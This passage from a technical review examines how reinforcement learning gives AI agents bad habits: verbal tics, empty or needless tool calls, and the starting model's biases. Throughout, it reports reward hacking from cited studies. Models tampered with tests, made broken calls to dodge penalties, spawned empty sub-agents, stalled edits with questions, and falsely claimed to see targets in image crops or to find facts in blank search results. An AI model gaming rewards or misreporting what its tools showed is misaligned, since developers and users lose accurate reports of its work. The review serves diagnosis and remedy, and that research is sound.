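This is partly because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. But OpenAI also points to a loop through its data. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, sometimes for the next model. If reinforcement learning has made a word more common in those outputs, the new model learns to use it from the examples, even if no reward ever favours it. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

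Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of a model's responses, and reinforcement learning multiplies its odds by five, raising its share to about 0.5%. Supervised learning tends to match the frequencies in its data, so a new model trained on those responses starts at about 0.5%. If the same reward is still active, another fivefold increase in the odds takes the word to 2.4%. If the developer has removed the reward, the word stays near 0.5%, and a KL penalty would only help to keep it there.

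OpenAI does not say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from these examples and how much from the model's own reinforcement learning. There is separate evidence that fine-tuning can pass on behaviour of this sort. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a student model on data from a teacher that had learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks. The student then exploited such flaws more often. The parallel with a verbal tic is loose, because the exploits had earned the teacher reward, but in both cases the behaviour is passed on through the fine-tuning data.

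Filtering the examples breaks the loop if the filter can detect the habit. Verbal tics are fairly easy to detect, though someone still has to check which words are tics. OpenAI found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Needless searches are harder to filter because a needless query can look exactly like a useful one.

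According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI used Codex's system prompt to instruct GPT-5.5 never to mention these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. An instruction like this suppresses the word without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin instructions removed.

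### Rewards that bred empty tool use

No published work traces a tool habit in a deployed model as fully as the goblin habit has been traced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours that earlier OpenAI research reported in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The card gives no cause, so the case is not evidence that a reward favoured the calculator calls.

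Some of the clearer reports of rewards going wrong in training describe reward hacking, and others describe accidental preferences, where the scoring favours some feature of outputs that still attempt the task. The goblins are an example of an accidental preference, since a response that mentions a goblin could still answer the question.

A bonus for calling a tool encourages models to hack the reward. The empty code blocks that Hong and colleagues observed are one example. *CodeDance* (2025) reports another, in a model that answers questions about images by writing code. When the reward reinforced every successful tool call, the model wrote code that contained only comments, which counted as a success because it ran without errors. Hong and colleagues went on to teach tool use from worked examples first, and then rewarded only accuracy and format.

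Partial credit can favour extra calls without any explicit bonus. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes small models trained to produce tool calls in a fixed format. When mistakes lost only part of the reward, the models tended to add further calls as a hedge, because a redundant call still received some reward. The researchers switched to a strict reward that gave nothing for such outputs. This looks more like an accidental preference than a hack, as the models were still attempting the right call.

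Leaving broken tool calls out of the reward can also encourage them. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on live use, with rewards based on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and that Composer learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

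With invented scores of +1 for success and −1 for failure, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected score of −0.6. If a broken call gets the attempt discarded, the attempt counts as 0, so a broken call gives a better expected score whenever the chance of success is below half. This is reward hacking, and Cursor fixed it by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

Composer's second problem is harder to classify. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost no reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues treat this as reward hacking too, although they do want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Because the reward never stopped favouring questions, the rate of editing would have kept falling. They noticed because they were tracking that rate, and they changed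 the reward to stabilise it.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a reward whose designers expected a hack and tried to prevent it. Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator that splits a task among sub-agents, which are copies of earlier models working in parallel. Left to the task reward, such an orchestrator may settle into doing everything alone, so Moonshot added a bonus for creating sub-agents:

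$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the model for creating sub-agents, the middle term rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete, and the last term scores the result. With the first term alone, the model could earn reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism" and classes as reward hacking. Moonshot lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result.

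Moonshot also limits the number of steps, counting the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and its two sub-agents take four and ten, the stage counts as eleven steps. Adding a third sub-agent that does three steps of pointless work leaves the count at eleven. The limit therefore doesn't encourage empty sub-agents, but it doesn't penalise them either. Once the bonuses have reached zero, any empty sub-agents that remain are ordinary needless calls, and training does little to remove them.

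Moonshot does not report how often spurious parallelism occurred. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tested finished models as orchestrators, found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, while Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Some of Kimi's parallel work evidently saved little time. It would take an audit of the training rollouts to establish whether the training reward caused this.

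The reward for a coding agent may now have many such terms. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one reward for well-formed tool calls, another that discourages repeating the same tool within a turn, and a third that encourages the model to batch its calls within an appropriate range. The third could favour a needless call if adding one brings a batch into the range. A developer can check for this by deleting a redundant call from a batch at the lower edge of the range and scoring the rollout again.

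## Checking which habits the starting model brings

Even with clean prompts and an unbiased reward, an agent can inherit bad habits from the starting model. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model already searches, writes code or guesses at some rate, and training raises or lowers each rate.

### Why common habits have an advantage

GRPO learns only from rollouts that the current policy produces, so it cannot directly reinforce a behaviour that never appears in them. Each run by Yang and colleagues produced about 15,000 rollouts. In a run of that size, a habit that the model shows once in a million rollouts would have about a 1.5% chance of appearing at all, while a habit it shows in 1% of rollouts would appear about 150 times.

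GRPO also needs groups in which some rollouts have the habit and others don't, and few groups contain both kinds when the habit is rare. If $h$ is the rate of the habit, its covariance with the advantage is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A, s) = h(1-h)\,(\bar A_{\text{with}} - \bar A_{\text{without}})$$

The last factor is the gap between the average advantages of rollouts with and without the habit. For the same gap, the covariance is about 25 times as large when the habit appears in 50% of rollouts as when it appears in 1%, which is why the habits in the earlier growth calculation grew slowly at first.

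*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, similarly concludes that reward hacking requires a policy strong enough to produce the output that triggers an error in the reward.

The one exception is that reinforcing one behaviour can make another more common, even if the model never produced the other during training, because a model's outputs share parameters. The size of this effect also depends on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

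### Training on coin flips

A reward that contains no information makes the starting model's influence easier to see. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and set each response's reward to 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers.

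The model also wrote code more often after training with random rewards. The share of its responses containing Python rose from 65.0% to 95.6%. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote what it predicted the output would be.

This model answered 60.9% of problems correctly when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. To test whether the code was helping, the researchers made every response begin "Let's solve this using Python", and accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

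Random rewards can't favour code for being useful, so something else must have made it more common. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its value at sampling time. While the probability stays within the permitted band, random rewards raise and lower it equally on average. Above the band, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, and below the band it does the reverse, so a probability that has drifted too far tends to move back.

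Clipping works differently for tokens that are already very likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a band of 20% either way. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the lower limit is 0.68. Clipping can therefore pull the token's probability back up but never down, so on average the token gains probability. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pulls roughly balance.

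Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably increase either code use or accuracy. Results varied widely between runs, some of which improved by chance. If the clipping explanation is right, the marker that opens a tool call could become more frequent in the same way wherever the model already writes it more than about 83% of the time, since 0.83 × 1.2 is about 1. Shao and colleagues did not test tool calls.

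### Contaminated benchmarks and other models

Wu and colleagues argue that the gain in accuracy came mostly from memorised problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a benchmark released later. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training text. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved the model on these, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

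They also found that, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template than with it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model getting used to the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by analysing the network and identifying layers that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall.

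Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculated bounds on the bias from clipping and concluded that it is too small to improve performance directly. They argue that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models, which contamination in Qwen's training data cannot explain. Shao and colleagues, however, had seen little or no gain in Llama models. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

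This dispute is mostly about accuracy, whereas the rise in code was measured directly by counting what the model wrote. Memorisation might explain some of that rise too, since Wu and colleagues found Python in answers that the model seemed to have memorised. A habit with a rate of 65% would also tend to become more common as outputs became less varied. Under all these explanations, a habit that is already common can grow even when the reward does not favour it. The evidence for the growth in code comes mainly from one family of models.

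### A habit planted by 1% of the examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and these examples can introduce a habit that the original model lacked. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submitted its solution as code, and the reward depended mainly on a test that the model could tamper with. A separate check, which did not count towards the reward, recorded whether the model had really solved the puzzle.

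OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, roughly 187, had passed by cheating, which the filter missed because it checked only the outcome.

When the researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They fine-tuned the others on the examples first and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, these models cheated on almost no puzzles, but several learned to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most probable token, and on 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same examples, stayed near zero.

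The researchers also built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. In all three small models they tested, cheating spread more slowly at 5% than at the higher levels. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the proportion of bad examples, but the number of bad examples also rose, from 100 to 400. A comparison with the first experiment suggests that the proportion does matter. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% with 187 bad examples among 15,599, but reached about 80% with 100 among 2,000.

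When the researchers removed every bad example before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

This is a case of reward hacking, because cheating passed the test and earned the reward. A needless search wouldn't directly help earn the reward, so a habit of searching needlessly might not grow in the same way from a few examples. The experiment still shows that a habit can be almost absent when reinforcement learning begins and later become dominant. As with OpenAI's goblins, a developer who reuses another model's outputs may need to check those outputs for the habit.

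In a course project, students taught a model with half a billion parameters to use a calculator on number puzzles, using about 5,000 examples from a larger model. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with the calculator always available. When tested without the calculator, this model had an accuracy of 0.036, compared with 0.368 for a model that had the same examples but no calculator during reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of the calculator-trained model's attempts still called the missing calculator.

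The students prevented this fall by gradually withdrawing the calculator over the first two-thirds of training. Accuracy without it was 0.368, and the pointless calls disappeared. The fall also did not occur when they started from a model that rarely used the calculator. After training with constant access, that model reached 0.579 without the calculator, so the strength of the initial habit seems to have mattered. Each condition had only one run and 50 test puzzles.

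### Calls to missing or unsuitable tools

A starting model may also tend to act when it should say that it can't do the task. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested for this with questions about 296 tools, and withheld the particular tool that each question needed. In one version, the user asked for the tool by name, but the model had no tools. In the other, the model had only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

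The right response was to say that the necessary tool was unavailable. A judge model counted a response as a failure if it claimed to have the tool, tried to call it or invented a substitute. Answering the question directly also counted toward the failure rate, because any answer given without the tool had to be invented.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Yang and colleagues also used. Yin and colleagues trained it with GRPO on synthetic tasks that required tools. In one run the model had to write out its reasoning before each call, and in another it called tools directly. They then tried two remedies on the model that wrote out its reasoning.

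| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an unsuitable tool | Reward on the tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

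Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely linked to reasoning, not to reinforcement learning in general. But the model trained without written reasoning also learned less, as its lower reward shows, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more. Qwen3-8B is a cleaner test because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing its parameters. Switching it on raised the failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when an unsuitable tool was available, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tool was available.

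Reinforcement learning on school mathematics alone also increased both kinds of failure. That training included no tools, so it could not have reinforced tool calls directly. This is an example of the exception described earlier, in which training on one behaviour changes another.

To look for a cause inside the network, the researchers compared its activity before and after the mathematics training using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 for tool questions in the early and middle layers, which suggests that the training disturbed how the model processes tool questions.

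The results from the tool training make this explanation less convincing. Similarity in the early layers fell only to about 0.86 to 0.88, and by similar amounts for mathematics and tool questions. Yet this model failed on every question with an unsuitable tool, so larger changes in activity did not go with more failures. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell correct responses from failed ones using the network's activity. The best classifiers used the later layers and were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal explanation.

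Explicitly telling the model not to use missing tools made almost no difference. DPO worked better, using pairs of responses that favoured admitting a tool was missing when it was and using the tool when it was available. It reversed about 62% of the increase in failures when no tool was available, but the model also lost nearly half the reward it had gained from training.

### A spurious correlation or a general bias?

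The tool training may have contained a spurious correlation. Every task needed a tool, so every success involved calling one, and there were no examples where the right response was to decline. The model might have learned to associate the layout of a tool prompt with making a call, much as Yang and colleagues' model associated a tag with searching.

But the test with no tools used a plain prompt, without a tool list or instructions for calling tools, and failures still rose to 90.2%. The increase after mathematics training is even harder to explain with a cue that predicts a tool, because the training data contained no tool calls.

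A general bias towards acting explains these results better. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or declining earns 0. An attempt with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ on average, so attempting is better than declining whenever $q$ is above zero, whatever the prompt looks like. If every training problem has an answer, the model never earns more by declining.

A general bias would raise the failure rate both with and without a particular prompt layout, so the difference between the two rates could stay near zero. A learned cue would increase that difference. Yin and colleagues did not vary the layout while keeping the questions the same, so a cue may still have contributed to the failures with an unsuitable tool. A developer could check by giving the model the same impossible requests with and without the layout, before and after training.

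### Auditing the starting model

The audit should use the model as it is when reinforcement learning begins, after any fine-tuning on examples. The developer samples several rollouts per training prompt, with the same tools, template and temperature as in training, then records how often each habit occurs and how often rollouts with and without it are correct.

The table below illustrates this check with measurements that Shao and colleagues made on MATH-500. The last column is the covariance between writing code and giving a right answer, calculated as $h(1-h)$ times the difference in accuracy between responses with and without code, where $h$ is the fraction of responses with code.

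| Starting model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −0.016 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −0.004 |

(The paper also gives 35.0% for the first model's accuracy without code, but only 28.0% fits its overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

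A positive covariance suggests that rewarding right answers will make code more common at first, and a negative one suggests that it will make code rarer. The three models whose code rates Shao and colleagues tracked fit this pattern. When right answers were rewarded, code became less common in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose sharply at first, then gradually declined as the model got better at solving problems without it. The developer should therefore repeat the audit during training.

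These figures compare different questions, so the developer should compare rollouts for the same question, as in the reward audit. Even that doesn't show that the habit causes success. To test this, the developer can force the habit, as Shao and colleagues did with the opening sentence about Python, or block it by disabling the tool. The habits to watch most closely are those that go with right answers but don't change accuracy when forced or blocked, because training is likely to strengthen them anyway.

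Detecting rare habits takes large samples. A habit that does not appear in 1,000 independent rollouts could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%, or 45 occurrences in a run of 15,000 rollouts. The fine-tuning examples are therefore worth searching too. In the puzzle experiment, about one in 83 of these examples showed cheating, although the fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first.

The audit should also include situations missing from the training prompts, such as requests that no available tool can meet and familiar tasks with the tools switched off. Starting models differ greatly in these situations. With no tool available, Yin and colleagues measured failure rates of 1.0% for Kimi K2 and 62.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both without added reasoning training. Without a baseline, a developer who finds a high failure rate after training can't tell how much of it the training caused.

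A few short training runs with random rewards can provide another baseline. If a habit grows consistently in these runs, it can spread without being correlated with success, so correcting the reward alone may not stop it. The developer should use several random seeds, because a habit can grow by chance in a single run.

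## Checking whether tool calls contribute to the answer

Checking the prompts, the reward and the starting model can show why an agent calls a tool, but not whether it uses the result. An image agent asked for the colour of a bicycle in a street photograph might crop the photograph, get back a picture of empty pavement and still answer correctly, because it could already see the bicycle in the full photograph. The right answer earns the reward, and GRPO then reinforces the request for the crop, the answer, and any statement in between that the crop shows a bicycle.

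An agent can ignore a tool result that would have helped, so an unused result doesn't always mean the call was needless. If a model answers 80% of its training questions correctly from the full image, and reading the crops carefully would let it answer half of the rest, careful reading raises the average reward by 0.10. Once the model can answer 95% from the full image, careful reading adds only 0.025. The incentive to use the crops therefore shrinks as the model improves, even if the agent keeps calling the tool.

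### Where the crops land

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether agents were cropping the right part of the image. It tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open seven-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained to crop images. The test questions came from V\*, a set about small objects in large photographs. GPT-4o was given each crop with the question and judged whether any object in the question was clearly visible. A rollout counted as faithful if at least one crop passed. Among rollouts with correct answers, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's were faithful. The other correct answers must have come from the full picture, the answer options or luck.

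Accuracy was a poor guide to these rates. DeepEyes answered correctly with a relevant crop on 49.7% of all V\* questions but only 6.7% of HR-Bench 8K questions, which use much larger images. Its accuracy fell far less, from 84.8% to 69.1%. GPT-4o may have missed some tiny objects, so the 6.7% figure is probably slightly too low. A low rate can also mean that an agent seldom crops. A third agent, Thyme, had a relevant crop and a correct answer on 7.0% of V\* questions, but it called a tool in fewer than 10% of its rollouts.

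To remedy this, Hou and colleagues rewarded the crops as well as the answer. A judge model scored each tool output on whether it gave any useful evidence for the question. The judge never saw the agent's reasoning or code, so the agent couldn't raise its score by describing a bad crop well. The average tool score had less weight in the reward than the correctness of the answer, and on tasks that needed no visual search it stayed near zero apart from penalties for obvious misuse. The resulting model, CodeV, had both a correct answer and a relevant crop on 68.0% of V\* questions, and its accuracy was 84.8%, the same as DeepEyes. When the researchers trained the same fine-tuned checkpoint with a reward for accuracy alone, the model increasingly answered without tools.

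Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, tested the same idea and also told the agent whether each crop had helped. Their agent judges its own crops in a second role, with a separate prompt. The verdict goes into the text that the agent reads next, and the software discards crops that the agent judged unhelpful. The same verdicts set the tool reward:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

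If a rollout makes three tool calls, and one crashes and another returns an irrelevant crop, its tool reward is one third. The tool reward adds at most 0.2 to the total reward, while a correct answer adds 1. The researchers gave the tool reward even when the answer was wrong. When they gave it only for correct answers, up to 18% of the agent's code failed to run, and the agent eventually avoided tools.

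The researchers then removed the two parts of the method in turn. A larger model with a different prompt judged how many of the correct rollouts that used crops had at least one helpful crop. For this comparison, they kept the crops that the agent would normally have discarded.

| Version of FaithEyes | Helpful crop, V\* | Helpful crop, HR-Bench 8K | Average accuracy on visual search |
|---|---|---|---|
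| Full method | 86.7% | 53.1% | 79.4% |
| Without verdicts in the text | 78.8% | 15.7% | 77.8% |
| Without the scaled reward | 75.5% | 9.8% | 78.1% |
| Without either | 72.2% | 4.6% | 76.1% |

On the largest images, the two changes together made helpful crops more than eleven times as common, while average accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. This is good evidence that agents crop badly partly because nothing rewards them for cropping well. But both studies assessed only what the crop showed, and an agent can crop the right region without using it to answer.

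### How much of the improvement comes from the tool

Comparing an agent's accuracy with and without the tool gives a more direct measure of what the tool contributes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, made this comparison throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to crop and zoom, with a reward only for correct answers, and tested both models every 80 updates on six sets of questions. They split the change in accuracy since the start of training into two parts:

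$$f_{\text{with}}(t) = f_{\text{without}}(t) + \Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)$$

The change in accuracy with the tool is the sum of the change in accuracy without it and the change in the advantage that the tool gives. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 65% with the tool and from 50% to 62% without it, then 12 of the 15 points come from the model itself and 3 from the tool.

The researchers added up the absolute size of each part over all of training. The tool's part made up 0.30 of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. A shrinking tool advantage counts as much as a growing one in these figures, so they aren't shares of the improvement. In Qwen3-VL, which had learned to crop before these runs, the tool's part was negative because accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it.

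A control run strengthens the result. Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool available, then tested all the models without tools. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. The models' ability to read the full picture therefore improved by about the same amount whether or not they had practised cropping.

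Training changed how the models used the tool, mainly by reducing the number of questions they got right without it but wrong with it. It helped less with questions they couldn't answer unaided. The researchers examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed when the tool was available. The model didn't call the tool on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On the 99 questions where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region 52 times and the right region 47 times. In 37 of those 47 cases, the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer.

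Some calls did contribute. At the end of training, cropping corrected 82 answers for Qwen2.5-VL and 187 for Qwen3-VL. Human reviewers and an AI judge agreed that the model had used the tool sensibly in 63% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 93% for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues don't propose a remedy, but they did try a small bonus for correct answers that included a call. In Qwen2.5-VL, the bonus increased both the number of answers that cropping corrected and the number that it made wrong.

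Other image agents depend heavily on their crops. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, gave six agents random crops instead of the ones they requested. On V\*, accuracy barely changed for DeepEyes (83.3% to 83.8%) or Thyme (83.2% to 82.2%), but it fell from 87.8% to 23.6% for Mini-o3 and from 91.1% to 30.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of the fall occurred because these two often noticed that the crop was wrong and kept trying until they ran out of calls. Their accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers made them answer at the limit.

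The same researchers measured the probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one, before and after each call. For DeepEyes, this difference grew by 0.412 on average after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random crop from elsewhere in the image, so about 87% of the increase did not require the relevant part of the image. Writing the call, or receiving any image, seems to have been enough to move the model towards its answer.

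### Rising accuracy and false claims about crops

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model every ten updates to track how this problem developed. Over 80 updates, its V\* accuracy without the cropping tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. With the tool, it ended at 85.5%, so the tool added about two points. On HR-Bench 4K, the final model scored two points lower with the tool than without it.

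They also checked what the agent wrote about its first crop. They replaced this crop with either one centred on the target or a random one that missed it, and a judge model recorded whether the agent claimed to see the target. At the start of training, the agent overlooked the target in 24.6% of the crops that contained it and claimed to see it in 51.7% of those that didn't. By the end, it claimed to see the target in every crop, whether or not the target was there.

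The finished agents made different errors on the same test:

| Agent | Denies a target that is there | Claims a target that is absent | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI (Zhao and colleagues' model) | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

CodeV's result shows the limit of rewarding good crops. Training taught the model to crop the right region, but its output usually said that the target was not visible there. The judge scored the crops without access to what the model wrote about them, so it did not penalize this error.

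Both errors may come from regularities in the training data, but nobody has tested this. Zhao and colleagues' accuracy figures for DeepEyes's own crops on V\* imply that about 72% of the crops showed the target. If crops in training were equally good, an agent that always claimed to see the target would usually be right. CodeV may have learned the opposite rule from its worked examples, some of which contained two crops. Wang, Xing and colleagues used the same collection for FaithEyes, and labelled the first crop in each two-crop example as unhelpful. An agent that learned from such examples that first crops tend to miss the target would deny seeing it and crop again.

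Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to questions that the model can answer without zooming. Their remedy is to train on questions where the correct crop helps the current model. Before each update, they have the model answer candidate questions from the full image alone, and then from the full image plus a correct crop that they supply. They keep a question if

$$\text{accuracy with the crop} - \text{accuracy without it} \ge \delta$$

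where $\delta$ is a minimum gain. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.25, and the model answers a question correctly in three of eight attempts without the crop and seven of eight with it. The gain is 0.5, so the question stays. If the model later gets seven of eight right either way, the question drops out. About 23% of the questions they checked passed the test. During the training itself, the model has to find the right region unaided.

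They added a small reward for answering correctly without a crop. It applies only if at least half of the 12 rollouts for a question are right and at least a quarter are right without cropping. This discourages needless calls. It also makes the selection more accurate, because a model that always crops gets little practice at answering directly, so its accuracy without the tool may understate what it can see.

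FaithTwI reached 90.1% on V\*, compared with 78.5% for its starting model. On HR-Bench 8K, the tool added nearly six points, raising the score from 71.5% to 77.3%. Both parts of the method were necessary for this gain. With the reward for direct answers but no selection, the model almost stopped cropping by update 24, and its score fell to 71.5%. With neither part, it cropped on 98% of training rollouts but scored only 71.9%.

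The more truthful claims about crops came mainly from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed it noticing that a crop had missed and trying again. Without selection or the reward for direct answers, the fine-tuned model still judged 91.9% of crops correctly, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Without fine-tuning, the model claimed to see the target in 96.3% of bad crops, even though it trained on selected questions. Choosing questions where the crop helps made the tool more useful, but was not enough to make the model describe its crops truthfully. This suggests that easy questions are not the only cause of the false claims.

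A developer could use the same selection for a search agent by comparing the current model's accuracy with and without a passage that contains the answer. The developer would need to know such a passage for each question, just as Zhao and colleagues needed to know where each object was.

### Search agents that ignore what they find

Search results are harder to check than crops, because a relevant page can appear in the transcript without affecting the reasoning. *Proof-of-Use* calls this "tool-call hacking", and also uses the term for agents that come to rely on very few of their tools. The researchers retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with an extra source of information and a reward for correct format and correct answers. After retraining, 94.6% of its calls were web searches, and only 3.2% opened a page to read it. It scored lower than the original on five of seven question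 sets.

Preferring one tool is reasonable if that tool works best. But the researchers' own agent, which had the same tools and a different reward, spread its calls more evenly and scored higher on all seven sets. This suggests that the retrained DeepResearcher was missing something useful. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because their agent had also learned from worked examples written by GPT-5. Those examples can't explain it alone, since a version trained only on them did much worse.

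To test whether the agents used their search results, the researchers replaced the text of some results with the single word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. Their own agent reported that it had found nothing relevant and tried another tool. The researchers describe this difference as consistent but don't report how often it occurred, so the evidence for this symptom is much weaker than the evidence for the preference for one tool.

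Their remedy makes the agent state after each result whether it was helpful, and cite the passages it will use. One part of the reward is for valid and consistent citations. Another tests whether the agent's judgement depends on the text. If the agent called a result helpful, the researchers replace the cited passages with text on another subject and measure the probability of "yes" again:

$$R_{\text{evidence}} = q - q'$$

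Here $q$ is the original probability and $q'$ is the probability after the replacement. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, while an agent that would have said "yes" regardless gets no reward. For results that the agent called unhelpful, the test is reversed by adding a relevant-looking passage. The third part of the reward at first mainly scores how well the cited passages support the answer, then shifts towards scoring correctness as the agent improves.

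The final reward is the average of the three parts, and it may encourage needless searches. Late in training, a correct answer without any search would earn at most about 1/3, because the two parts for using evidence would both be zero. A correct answer with one properly cited search could earn (1 + 0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.9, so an agent would earn more by looking up a fact it already knows. *Proof-of-Use* does not report whether this happened. Zhao and colleagues' reward for answering directly instead discourages searching.

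Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, reward each step that depends on the latest search results. They compute the probability of the agent's next step $a$ twice, once normally and once with the model unable to attend to the new evidence $E$:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\left[\log \pi(a \mid h, E) - \log \pi(a \mid h, E\ \text{masked})\right]$$

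Here $h$ is the rollout so far and $m$ is the number of tokens in the step. A score near zero means the agent would probably have written the same thing without the evidence. Guo and colleagues report that this reward made agents less likely to reason from a prior guess and improved accuracy on most of their seven test sets. An agent could still score well by quoting a passage and then keeping its original guess, because the quoted text is more probable when the passage is in context.

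### Spurious correlation or weak incentive

Few of these findings show that an agent learned a spurious correlation. The crop rates in *CodeV* describe agents after training, so they can't show what training strengthened. The results from FaithEyes and from Ma and colleagues fit a simpler explanation, that rewarding answers gives the model little reason to crop well or to read its crops.

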